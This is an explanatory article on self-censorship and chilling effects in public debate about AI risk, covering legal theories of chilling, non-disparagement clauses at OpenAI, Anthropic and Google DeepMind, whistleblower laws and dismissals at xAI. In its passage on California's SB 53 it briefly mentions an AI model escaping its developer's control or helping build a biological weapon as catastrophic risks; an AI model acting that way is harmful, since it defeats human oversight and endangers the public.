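# Anonymity, self-censorship and chilling effects in public discussion of AI risk

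## What counts as self-censorship and what counts as a chilling effect

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. People who build or study AI disagree about how large that risk is, and some of them say less in public than they believe, or speak only anonymously. *Self-censorship* means holding back or softening a view one could state, because of the reaction one expects. A *chilling effect* occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear a penalty, even one that might never come. The terms overlap a good deal, but someone can self-censor without fearing a penalty, for instance to spare a friend's feelings.

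The dispute over AI risk reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the makers of the most capable AI systems, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) noted that many AI researchers share some version of Coxon's worry and others do not. Sceptics tend to reply that nobody has a sound way to estimate such odds. The people whose speech is at issue are company staff, academics, employees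 of non-profits such as METR (which evaluates AI models), and professional commentators on the subject. Each group includes both worried and sceptical people, and either can be outnumbered at work.

### Fear of punishment

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American constitutional law. The Supreme Court took it up in the 1950s and 1960s, often in cases about anti-communist statutes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, Justice William Brennan worried that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim, they would hold back true claims as well as false ones, because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. Kendrick's *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* describes how courts therefore protect some false statements, such as honest mistakes, so that people who are unsure of their facts will still risk saying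 true things.

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, built a general theory from such rulings. Legal scholars still treat it as the standard account, and Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, explains it at length before attacking it. According to the theory, a law that punishes some speech can also deter similar speech that is lawful. Legal rules are imprecise and courts make mistakes, so even a speaker who is right about the law faces some chance that a court will decide otherwise. A rational speaker takes that chance into account, and keeps quiet if the punishment is heavy enough. Schauer called the theory a "branch of decision theory". He did not count it as a chilling effect when a law deters speech that it validly forbids, because that is the law's purpose.

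Schauer had in mind penalties imposed by the state: fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of a government benefit. Many lawyers also limit the term to the effects of state action. Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect as the indirect deterrence of a speaker by governmental action. Others use the term more broadly. Calvert (2025), in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, counts job loss, social ostracism and violence among the consequences that can chill speech. The broader sense is more useful here because employers, funders and crowds of strangers online are far more likely than public prosecutors to be in a position to punish an AI researcher for an opinion.

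### Conforming to a norm

Penney accepts Schauer's view of uncertainty but thinks he was wrong about how it affects people. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people do not reliably weigh the drawbacks of an action against its benefits, and most people know little about the law meant to deter them. One review that Penney cites described the effect of deterrence as "modest to negligible". Most of that evidence comes from criminal law, though, and may not apply well to an engineer whose lawyer has just explained every line of her severance agreement to her.

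On Penney's account, people who are unsure how to act copy what others do. In a classic experiment from the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, and its apparent movement was an optical illusion. People gave widely varying answers when alone, but drifted towards a common figure when they answered aloud in groups of three. They stuck to that figure when Sherif later tested them alone again. Penney holds that a chilling effect works in much the same way. People who do not know what the law, their boss or their audience will tolerate do whatever seems normal. Sometimes they stay silent, but Penney argues that more often they keep talking and say more conventional things.

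The two accounts lead to different predictions. If Schauer is right, a vague law should silence many people. Penney expects a general statute to have the weakest effect, surveillance a stronger one, and a threat addressed to one person the strongest. In a study published in 2017, Penney gave internet users scenarios of each kind, and their answers matched that order. This is weaker support for Penney's account than it appears, because a legal threat addressed to one person also raises the chance of punishment, so Schauer could have predicted that it would frighten people more than a statute does. The participants were also responding to scenarios rather than to real threats.

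Schauer's and Penney's accounts are easier to tell apart when nobody can punish anyone for speaking. On Schauer's account there should then be no chill, but Penney would still expect people to conform to the norms around them. That pressure would fall on people worried about extinction in a university department where colleagues laugh at the idea, and on doubters in a safety non-profit where everyone quotes double-digit odds of doom. Conformity can also make people harsher. Where abuse is the norm, as in some online groups, Penney expects newcomers to become more abusive. The accounts also imply different remedies, since clearer rules and smaller penalties should free Schauer's speaker to talk, while Penney's would first need to see other people dissent.

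### Other reasons for silence

Silence alone is weak evidence of self-censorship or a chilling effect, because there are at least five other reasons for it. One is a binding duty of secrecy. The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal, whom Penney quotes, defines self-censorship as withholding information voluntarily "in the absence of formal obstacles", and a valid non-disclosure agreement is a formal obstacle. (Non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of a company, are harder to classify because they cover opinions and facts that are already public.) Another reason is caution about dangerous information. A researcher who finds that a model can help someone design a pathogen has good reason to publish a warning but leave out the method, and would leave it out even if nobody could blame her for including it.

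Some people say little about AI risk because it doesn't interest them. Plenty of machine-learning researchers would rather discuss their own work. Others have no settled view to hide, either because they have never thought the question through or because they have thought hard about it and are still unsure.

Real uncertainty is the hardest of these to tell apart from fear. Psychologists distinguish two motives for conforming, the desire to be right and the desire for approval, and Penney draws on both. Suppose an academic puts the chance of extinction at 1%, then learns that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, has put it at 10% to 20%. If she raises her estimate because Hinton probably knows something she doesn't, she has sincerely changed her mind. If she still believes 1% but stops saying so because her colleagues would think her complacent, she is censoring herself.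 An outsider would hear the same thing in both cases, and she may not be certain herself which she is doing.

The right question is whether someone who stays silent would speak if she knew that nobody would think worse of her or retaliate, but this is very hard to answer from outside. Kendrick points out that any claim about chilling depends on predictions of how speakers would behave under conditions that do not hold. American judges have struggled with this for decades. In *Laird v. Tatum*, people who objected to the Army's surveillance of domestic political groups told the Supreme Court that it was chilling their speech, and the Court replied that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough to bring a case. In *Meese v. Keene*, the Court heard the case of a man who wanted to show foreign films that the government had labelled "political propaganda", because he could point to the damage to his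 reputation and his chances of re-election. *Chill*, a 2026 law review article, criticises the Court for never settling on a test.

### A rule for deciding whether to speak

Schauer's reasoning fits on one line. Let *B* be what speaking is worth to the speaker, *p* the chance of a penalty, and *L* the size of the penalty. The person speaks when

*B* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose an engineer has left an AI company and still holds $2 million of its shares. She wants to publish a lawful but critical essay, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will find some way to cancel her shares if she publishes it. Her expected loss is 0.02 × $2,000,000, or $40,000. If speaking is worth $30,000 to her, she stays silent, even though the company has done nothing and probably never would have. *B* includes only her own benefit from speaking, so it leaves out the essay's value to potential readers, which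 might be far more than $40,000.

Almost everyone would mind losing a dollar more if they had few left, and the expected loss of $40,000 ignores this. Suppose that she owns $2.5 million, including the $2 million in shares, and that halving her wealth would hurt her equally whatever she started with (economists call this logarithmic utility). Losing the shares would leave her with a fifth of her wealth. For her, a 2% chance of that is as bad as a certain loss of about 3.2% of everything she owns (0.02 × ln 5 ≈ 0.032), or roughly $79,000, which is nearly twice the expected loss. A former colleague in the same financial position who values speaking at $60,000 would therefore keep quiet because she is risk-averse, although she would publish if she cared only about expected dollars. If she had only $100,000 outside the shares, the equivalent certain loss would rise to about $124,000.

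The 2% is a guess. If the contract is vague, 5% may seem just as reasonable, and the expected loss is then $100,000 before accounting for risk aversion. Penney acknowledges that legal scholars have long expected people to over-comply with unclear rules for this reason.

Penney would surely be right to object that almost nobody does this arithmetic, but the rule still shows how a small chance of a large loss can silence someone. It also explains why people tone down their opinions, which Penney attributes to conformity. The engineer's third option is to write a milder essay. Suppose it is worth only $12,000 to her but lowers the chance of losing the shares to 0.2%. The expected loss is then $4,000, so she publishes it. Readers get a toned-down opinion that she reached by calculation, without copying anybody.

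### Four hard cases

An engineer who keeps a trade secret is neither self-censoring nor subject to a chilling effect, because she has a duty not to tell. But suppose she also believes, from published reports alone, that her employer tests its models too hastily, and says nothing because she can't work out what her agreement covers. This is the kind of chilling effect Schauer described, because the speech is lawful and she is silent only because she doubts what she may say.

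Whether a researcher who changes "extinction" to "serious harm" is self-censoring depends on her reason. If her co-authors have persuaded her that the evidence supports only the weaker phrase, she has revised her view and is not censoring herself. If she still expects extinction but fears for her next grant, she has self-censored and the fear has chilled her speech, even though she has published a paper on the subject. Norton (2025) points out in *Fear and Free Speech* that people who fear government punishment may express themselves differently as well as less. Another researcher may fear nothing but choose the milder phrase because she thinks officials will stop reading at "extinction". She is self-censoring, because she holds back a view to avoid a reaction she expects, but this is not a chilling effect, because nobody is threatening her. The same distinctions apply to a sceptic who thinks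 the risk is negligible but writes "uncertain".

**A sceptic avoids an argument with colleagues.** If she has had the same argument many times and is tired of it, that is lack of interest. If she would enjoy the argument but expects people to be cold to her afterwards, she is censoring herself. Whether to call it a chilling effect depends on how much the coldness harms her. Being left off the next project is a penalty, while an awkward afternoon hardly counts. Penney's account fits this case better than Schauer's, since there may be no rule involved and no one who has decided to punish her. If she goes further and pretends to agree, social scientists call that preference falsification.

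**An employee signs an open letter anonymously, listed only as a current member of staff at an AI company.** She has stated her opinion, so on a strict reading she has not censored it. But if she left off her name for fear of losing her job, that fear has chilled part of what she would otherwise have said. In terms of the rule, leaving off the name lowers *p*, and probably *B* as well, because readers cannot judge who is speaking. An organiser who has checked where she works can restore some of her signature's weight. Youn discusses a comparable lawsuit over petition signers who feared that private citizens would harass them if their names came out.

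Judges disagree about how much proof of such fear to demand. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), six justices struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, although the state kept the list confidential. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had not required the charities to show that the rule burdened anyone. An anonymous signature on an open letter doesn't prove fear either, because some anonymous signers are afraid for their jobs and others may only want to avoid emails about the letter.

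## Contracts that forbid criticism, and the law that limits them

An AI company's employee who wants to know what she may say has good reason to check her contract first for two kinds of term. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers confidential information, such as test results for an unreleased model. A non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even when it is based only on published news. Reporters often call both of them NDAs, which obscures the fact that a company can drop its ban on criticism and leave the duty of secrecy in place.

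### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity in the company, which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages as they work. Someone who resigns normally keeps whatever has vested, just as she keeps the salary she has already earned.

Until May 2024, OpenAI put this earned pay at risk. When employees with equity resigned, the company sent them a "general release", a document in which they gave up legal claims against OpenAI and promised never to make disparaging or derogatory statements about it to anyone. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, they could lose all their vested equity. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, although their original contracts had allowed sixty days. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, traces the company's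 exit agreements back to at least 2017, but the earliest leavers had worked for a non-profit and had no equity to lose.

Anyone who signed the agreement and then broke it also became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, so a former employee whose blog post frightened off an investor could in principle owe more than she owned. Because OpenAI was a private company, she could sell her equity only at occasional sales that it organised, and it could exclude her from them.

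She also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". The programmer Simon Willison quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, as writing that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. The secrecy was arguably the worst part, because people who don't know that a former employee is barred from criticism will take her silence for contentment instead of discounting it.

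Even people who had signed disagreed about how much they had promised. One term forbade interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its investors, suppliers and staff, and the LessWrong post took this to cover almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been subject to one of the agreements, thought it only stopped former employees from stealing the company's business relationships, and the post's authors conceded that he might be right. Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, had assumed when she signed that reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed. On Schauer's theory, such vagueness chills lawful speech.

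### One refusal and the company's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, resigned two years later and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. TIME valued the equity at stake at about $2 million. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, put it at 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo had offered that figure as a rough guess because the equity was hard to value. Those estimates imply that he was prepared to see his family's wealth fall from about $2.35 million to about $350,000.

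By Schauer's reasoning, someone gives up the money only if being free to speak is worth more to him. Very few people would pay $2 million for the right to publish criticism they haven't yet written. We can therefore infer little from the signatures of Kokotajlo's colleagues about whether they had anything critical to say.

Even after refusing, he was bound by a duty of confidentiality that he had accepted when he joined and that outlasted his job. But he could describe the agreement he had turned down, and in May 2024 Piper published her report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his apology, in which he wrote of the threat to cancel equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

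Within days Piper had obtained company documents that seemed to contradict this. Gizmodo reported that Altman had signed some of the provisions that let OpenAI take equity back, and that its chief operating officer had signed the restrictive exit agreement. Altman clearly had the chance to know, though executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, went further in a declaration filed with a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The judge refused to accept the brief, partly because it made factual assertions that didn't help with the legal questions then before the court. The refusal is not evidence for or against the accusation.

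On 23 May 2024 OpenAI confirmed it was releasing most of its former staff from the ban on criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. The only exception to the release was for former staff whom OpenAI had promised not to disparage in return, and in those cases both promises still stood.

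### Counting who signed and who was released

The LessWrong post listed former OpenAI staff and estimated that over 500 people "may have signed". By then, only five had publicly reported being released. AIWI later cited the post for the stronger claim that the agreements had "already bound" over 500 people. The list was incomplete and included people who had never signed. Three of the prominent people the post first singled out reported signing nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know the true number.

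The five public statements are an even worse guide to how many people OpenAI had released, and Piper's account deserves more weight. She replied under the post that the release was wide. Around half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later told her that OpenAI had freed them, and many others confirmed the same. (Those who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to email the company and ask.) If a quarter of all signers had still been bound, the chance that six picked at random were all free would be only about 18% (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18), and if half had still been bound, it would be under 2%. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, but Piper could see no trait that would have let OpenAI pick them out, and she had heard from nobody whom the company had failed to release.

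The exception for mutual promises probably covered very few people, but they were important. Piper named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and thought the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI, were probably in the same position. If she was right, the heads of one leading AI company had promised not to criticise another, at a time when the public might have wanted to know what each company thought of the other's safety work.

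One early employee explained why someone released from a ban on criticizing OpenAI might not say so. OpenAI's email lifted the ban but left the secrecy term in place, so announcing the release would have revealed an agreement that the employee had promised never to mention. The employee spoke publicly only after writing back for permission and getting it.

The post proposed a remedy called a non-disparagement canary. Some internet and telephone companies used to publish a statement that they had never received a secret government demand for data, and would delete it if one arrived. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest conspicuous. This works only if many people take part. If OpenAI has freed 90% of signers but only 1% of those freed announce it, a signer who stays silent still has about a 10%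 chance of being bound, so outsiders learn almost nothing from her silence. If 80% announce it, the chance rises to 36%, which is informative, but most of the silent signers would still be free to criticise the company.

The authors worried most about former staff who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. Hilton replied that people in such jobs rarely criticise individual companies in public because they want to appear neutral, and that several of the jobs required them to give up their equity. That is a fair point about their behaviour, but it doesn't address whether others could trust their work. An evaluator can disclose that she owns OpenAI equity, but if she had also promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret, readers of her evaluation could not have taken it into account.

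### Anthropic's clauses

In mid-2024 a LessWrong user wrote that Anthropic, too, had asked at least some staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company now thought this practice conflicted with its mission and had begun removing the terms. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised concerns about its safety.

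McCandlish also regretted that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 disputed this, saying the agreement expressly forbade any discussion of its existence. McCandlish then wrote that he was not claiming Anthropic had never used confidential clauses, only that it no longer held anyone to the secrecy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its mutual agreements in force. It released the former employee from the whole agreement, who later wrote that the company had not behaved that badly.

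The defence is a good one as far as money is concerned. In an ordinary severance deal, the company offers a departing employee something new, perhaps a few weeks' pay, in exchange for her promises. If she would rather speak, she can turn the money down and be no poorer than before. OpenAI's departing employees had to sign to keep what they had already earned. But Anthropic's agreements were hardly better for the audience. Someone reading a former employee's bland remarks about Anthropic in 2023 had no more idea that a contract might lie behind them than someone reading similar remarks about OpenAI.

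McCandlish's exception for safety concerns plainly covers a former employee who thinks Anthropic is careless, but it may not cover one who thinks the company exaggerates the danger to sell its products.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TIME counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and some signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements allowed them to complain only to the companies that might be at fault.

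The signers made four demands of AI companies:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, and let staff take such concerns to the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
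4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand is the strongest, because it would sometimes override an NDA. The signers accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process where one exists. The first demand would burden a company far less, since it protects opinions and public facts. All four concern people who want to warn of a danger. A researcher who thinks her colleagues' fears are overblown would benefit only from the culture of open criticism, and perhaps not much.

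Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements might have prevented them from saying more. That may well be true, but a group with nothing worse to reveal would have said just as little. The case for the four demands doesn't depend on which is true, because people can't show that they have little to tell unless they are free to speak.

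### The Google DeepMind clause

On 3 November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Google DeepMind staff were protesting against a non-disparagement clause in their contracts. The clause continues to apply after people leave, and employees have petitioned their bosses to remove it, according to the A.V. Club's summary of the report, *Google DeepMind researchers want out of NDA to discuss AI risks*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the same report, notes that many had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job. Dozens of staff at the London laboratory had joined a discussion group about the clause, and some of them compared it to Orwell's *1984*.

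Google told the *Post* that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones.

Google's assurance, as The A.V. Club relays it, covers former employees, so it does not apply to a current employee who criticises the company. Google could also change its plan. Barnes faced a similar problem in 2024, when OpenAI emailed her that it "does not intend to enforce" the terms in some of her documents, although the original agreement could be changed only by a document signed by both sides. Google has also changed only new contracts, which frees its newest recruits, who know least about the company, but leaves researchers who have watched it for a decade under the old terms.

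The petition would also achieve less than some of the coverage implied. If Google dropped the clause, a researcher could write that the company was moving too fast, or that its warnings about AI were overdone, and argue the point from public evidence. She still could not publish internal test results, because her duty of confidentiality would remain.

### Whether an unenforceable clause does harm

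Some of the people who signed OpenAI's agreement support the view that a clause is harmless if no court would enforce it and the company doesn't plan to sue. Barnes could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, and she later learned from legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. Hilton pointed out that suing anyone would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, and thought that some signers might not even have noticed the clause, in which case it couldn't have silenced them.

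One DeepMind employee told the *Post* the opposite: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." But an unenforceable clause doesn't prove that Google meant to intimidate anyone. Lawyers copy terms from old templates, and a company may keep a clause for years because nobody has deleted it. Still, a clause can frighten people whatever its purpose. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that her former employer will sue her over an essay. She expects to win, but defending herself would cost $500,000, and in American courts the winner usually pays her own lawyers. Her expected loss is $5,000, which is more than most essays are worth to their writers. She also can't be sure that the clause is unenforceable until a judge rules on it.

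A sense of honour can also keep people quiet. Barnes thought that signing had probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. A court ruling would not remove that motive. If other signers feel the same way, an unenforceable clause silences conscientious people the most, and their criticism would probably be the fairest. For example, the early OpenAI employee had been released from the company's ban on criticism, but didn't mention the release until given permission because a promise of secrecy remained.

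Non-disparagement clauses therefore do some harm, though critics may overrate it. Barnes believed that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies beyond a few people they trusted. She put confidentiality agreements first among the causes, then the informal ways companies can make life harder for critics, then researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She did not list the non-disparagement clause among the biggest forces, but it is by far the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since a company that will never use the clause loses nothing by signing a waiver.

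### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have strong reasons to keep some things secret. Rivals would like to know how a company trains its models, and criminals would like to know which safeguards fail. Staff also see customers' data and colleagues' private affairs, which need protecting. Employees who expect any message to end up in a newspaper will write fewer frank memos, including about risk, so a company with no secrecy could chill discussion among the people best placed to fix a problem. Secrecy also helps outside evaluators, because a company is more willing to show them an unreleased model if it trusts them to keep the details confidential. The Right to Warn signers accepted much of this reasoning.

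A ban on criticism is harder to defend, but there is an argument for one. In the discussion of Anthropic's clauses, someone who had obtained two severance templates for a startup, one from a major investor and one from a law firm, found such bans in both. This person argued that dismissed employees often don't know the full reasons they lost their jobs, and that the employer can't easily correct them in public without revealing private information or risking a lawsuit. Severance pay helps both sides avoid further conflict. This seems a reasonable argument for an open, time-limited clause about a particular dismissal, but it does little to justify a lifelong ban on someone who resigned. The same person defended secrecy about severance terms, arguing that other departing employees might demand the same money. However, a company can keep the sum confidential and still let people say they have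 promised not to criticise it.

Companies can also reply that a worried employee can raise concerns internally. In 2024 McCandlish pointed to an anonymous line for reporting breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules about what precautions its models require. An employee who tried it said that the reporter writes to a platform run by an outside firm, can use a personal computer, and receives a random password for exchanging further messages. Reports went either to McCandlish, the officer responsible for the policy, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled them. Amodei is the chief executive's sister, and other users of the forum objected that complaints about him should go to someone else. The employee agreed to suggest this change. He also admitted that anonymity does little to protect a reporter when only one person could have known the facts.

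AIWI examined six cases in which named insiders at AI and technology companies had raised concerns, and found that they had tried internal channels before going outside. Because AIWI chose people who had become whistleblowers, its sample leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem, so the cases do not show that internal channels usually fail.

### What the law protects

The law limits these contracts. In 2023 the US National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, although the decision did not apply to supervisors (IT Brew, 2024). Whistleblower law also protects certain reports, whatever the employee has signed.

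| Measure | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
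| EU AI Act, through the EU whistleblower directive, since August 2026 | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a superior |
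| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Information that tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or certain other wrongs | The employer or a listed regulator, and others under strict conditions |

SB 53 comes closest to what the Right to Warn signers wanted, because it lets an employee report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer may not use a contract to prevent a covered report, and the largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff responsible for such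 risks. A product engineer who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

SB 53 could also help sceptics. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the wording isn't limited to statements that play the risk down. An employee on the risk team with evidence that her company had knowingly exaggerated a danger could try reporting it as a breach.

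The European rules cover far more people but a narrower subject, because the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive only to breaches of the act itself. Whistleblowers may go public, for instance, if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. People cannot waive these rights by contract. The rules do not protect DeepMind's London staff for their work in Britain, because Britain has left the EU.

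In Britain, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger to health or safety even where no law forbids the danger, and any contract term is void so far as it would stop her. She must reasonably believe the information tends to show that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is "likely" to be endangered. The word "likely" makes this harder for warnings about AI risk, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal read it as more probable than not. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could argue that a 10% chance of death is already a danger. That sounds right, but a tribunal would decide whether it agreed only after she had taken the risk of speaking out.

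The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give American workers outside California protections similar to those in SB 53, and would not limit them to risk teams. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in 2025, and it is still a proposal. AIWI thinks Kokotajlo's refusal helped bring about both SB 53 and this bill, though it admits it can't trace a direct link.

A whistleblower who wins under any such law may still not recover everything they lost. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, then brought two legal cases and won both. According to AIWI, he received about £10,000 in compensation and has not found work since.

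### Reporting a danger and publishing an opinion

Suppose an engineer on a Californian company's risk team learns that her managers have ignored a test in which a new model gave useful help with making a pathogen. If she sends the results to the state attorney general, SB 53 protects her. Suppose she instead publishes an essay that uses no inside information and argues that her employer's plans carry a 10% chance of human extinction. SB 53 does not protect her, because she has disclosed no information to any of the recipients the law lists. It also does not protect a colleague who publishes a rebuttal calling the company's talk of extinction a marketing device.

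Moving to Europe would not help either of them much. The EU directive protects people who report breaches, and an estimate of risk is not a breach. In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure needs enough factual content to tend to show one of the wrongs listed in the statute. A bare opinion about where AI is heading would probably not qualify.

Other laws may cover part of the gap. California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, a phrase its courts have read broadly enough that an essay for or against regulating AI might count. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) a British appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify for protection under discrimination law, and someone with a serious conviction about AI might try the same argument. The First Amendment, however, restrains the government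 and not private employers.

Somewhat perversely, whistleblower law gives its best protection to an engineer who hands over internal test results, which her company has some legitimate reason to guard, and almost none to one who gives only her opinion and reveals no secrets. Legislators wrote it this way because a regulator can investigate a failed test but can do very little with an opinion. However, much of the public argument about AI risk is over judgements that no single document could settle, and people outside the companies want to know what those inside believe. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the odds of extinction was such a judgement, and whistleblower law would have given him very little protection if Anthropic had objected to it.

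## Jobs, funding and legal pressure

Most American employment is "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, or for no reason. An AI company that dislikes an engineer's posts can therefore fire her even if she never promised not to criticise it. Outside critics can also face legal pressure from AI companies, and many depend on a few donors for funding.

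### Dismissals at xAI

On 8 February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted his ranking of AI models for writing code. He put several OpenAI models at the top and xAI's unreleased Grok 3 just below them, marked "expected, tbd". Four days later he announced his resignation. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* (2025) reproduces his explanation that xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job because even mentioning Grok 3 disclosed confidential information. He pointed out that xAI's own blog and many of Musk's posts had already mentioned it.

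Windows Central and Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* both rely on De Kraker's account of xAI's reason, which is one side of the dispute. Musk replied to him, "That's weird", which neither confirms nor denies the account. A better defence of xAI is that readers may assume an employee has seen how an unreleased model performs, so if he ranks it below a rival's, they may treat his guess as a leak. xAI released Grok 3 the following week and could reasonably have asked him to wait. But threatening to fire him seems disproportionate, and any colleague with a more serious criticism had good reason to see the threat as a warning.

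Another xAI employee left in 2025 after posting about human extinction. He had written that humanity could pass the torch to a more intelligent species, and when someone replied that they would prefer their child to live, he called this selfish. He has also written that ideally people would coexist peacefully with superintelligent AI, and that he thinks such an AI is valuable enough to justify the risk of extinction. A thread on a developers' forum, *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction*, claims that xAI dismissed him. It is poor evidence that he was fired, because it cites no document or company statement, and the person who started it was asking other users what had happened.

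If xAI did fire him, many people would sympathise with the company, since an employer that builds powerful AI has some reason to want engineers who care whether humanity survives. But he fits neither of the usual camps, because he took the danger seriously and thought the risk worth taking. Anyone at an AI company who privately agrees with him now has a reason to keep quiet, though the public has an interest in knowing how many such people there are.

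Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaints he made inside the company, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) quotes his claim that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Kim's lawyers probably chose the word "unlawful" deliberately, because California's older whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking. The complaint gives only Kim's side, and xAI did not immediately respond to reporters.

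One former employee described surviving at xAI by "shutting up", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* (2026). Musk has said some of the departures from xAI were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". xAI may not be typical of the industry. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon "shameful" while he still worked at the company.

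### Review before publication

Even researchers who never post opinions usually need their employer's approval to publish papers. At AI companies, managers and sometimes lawyers read drafts and can ask for changes, delay a paper or stop it. They have good reasons to check for plain mistakes and for confidential or dangerous information. A company that is about to sell shares to the public has another reason to check, because American securities law limits what it may say beforehand about its prospects. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026.

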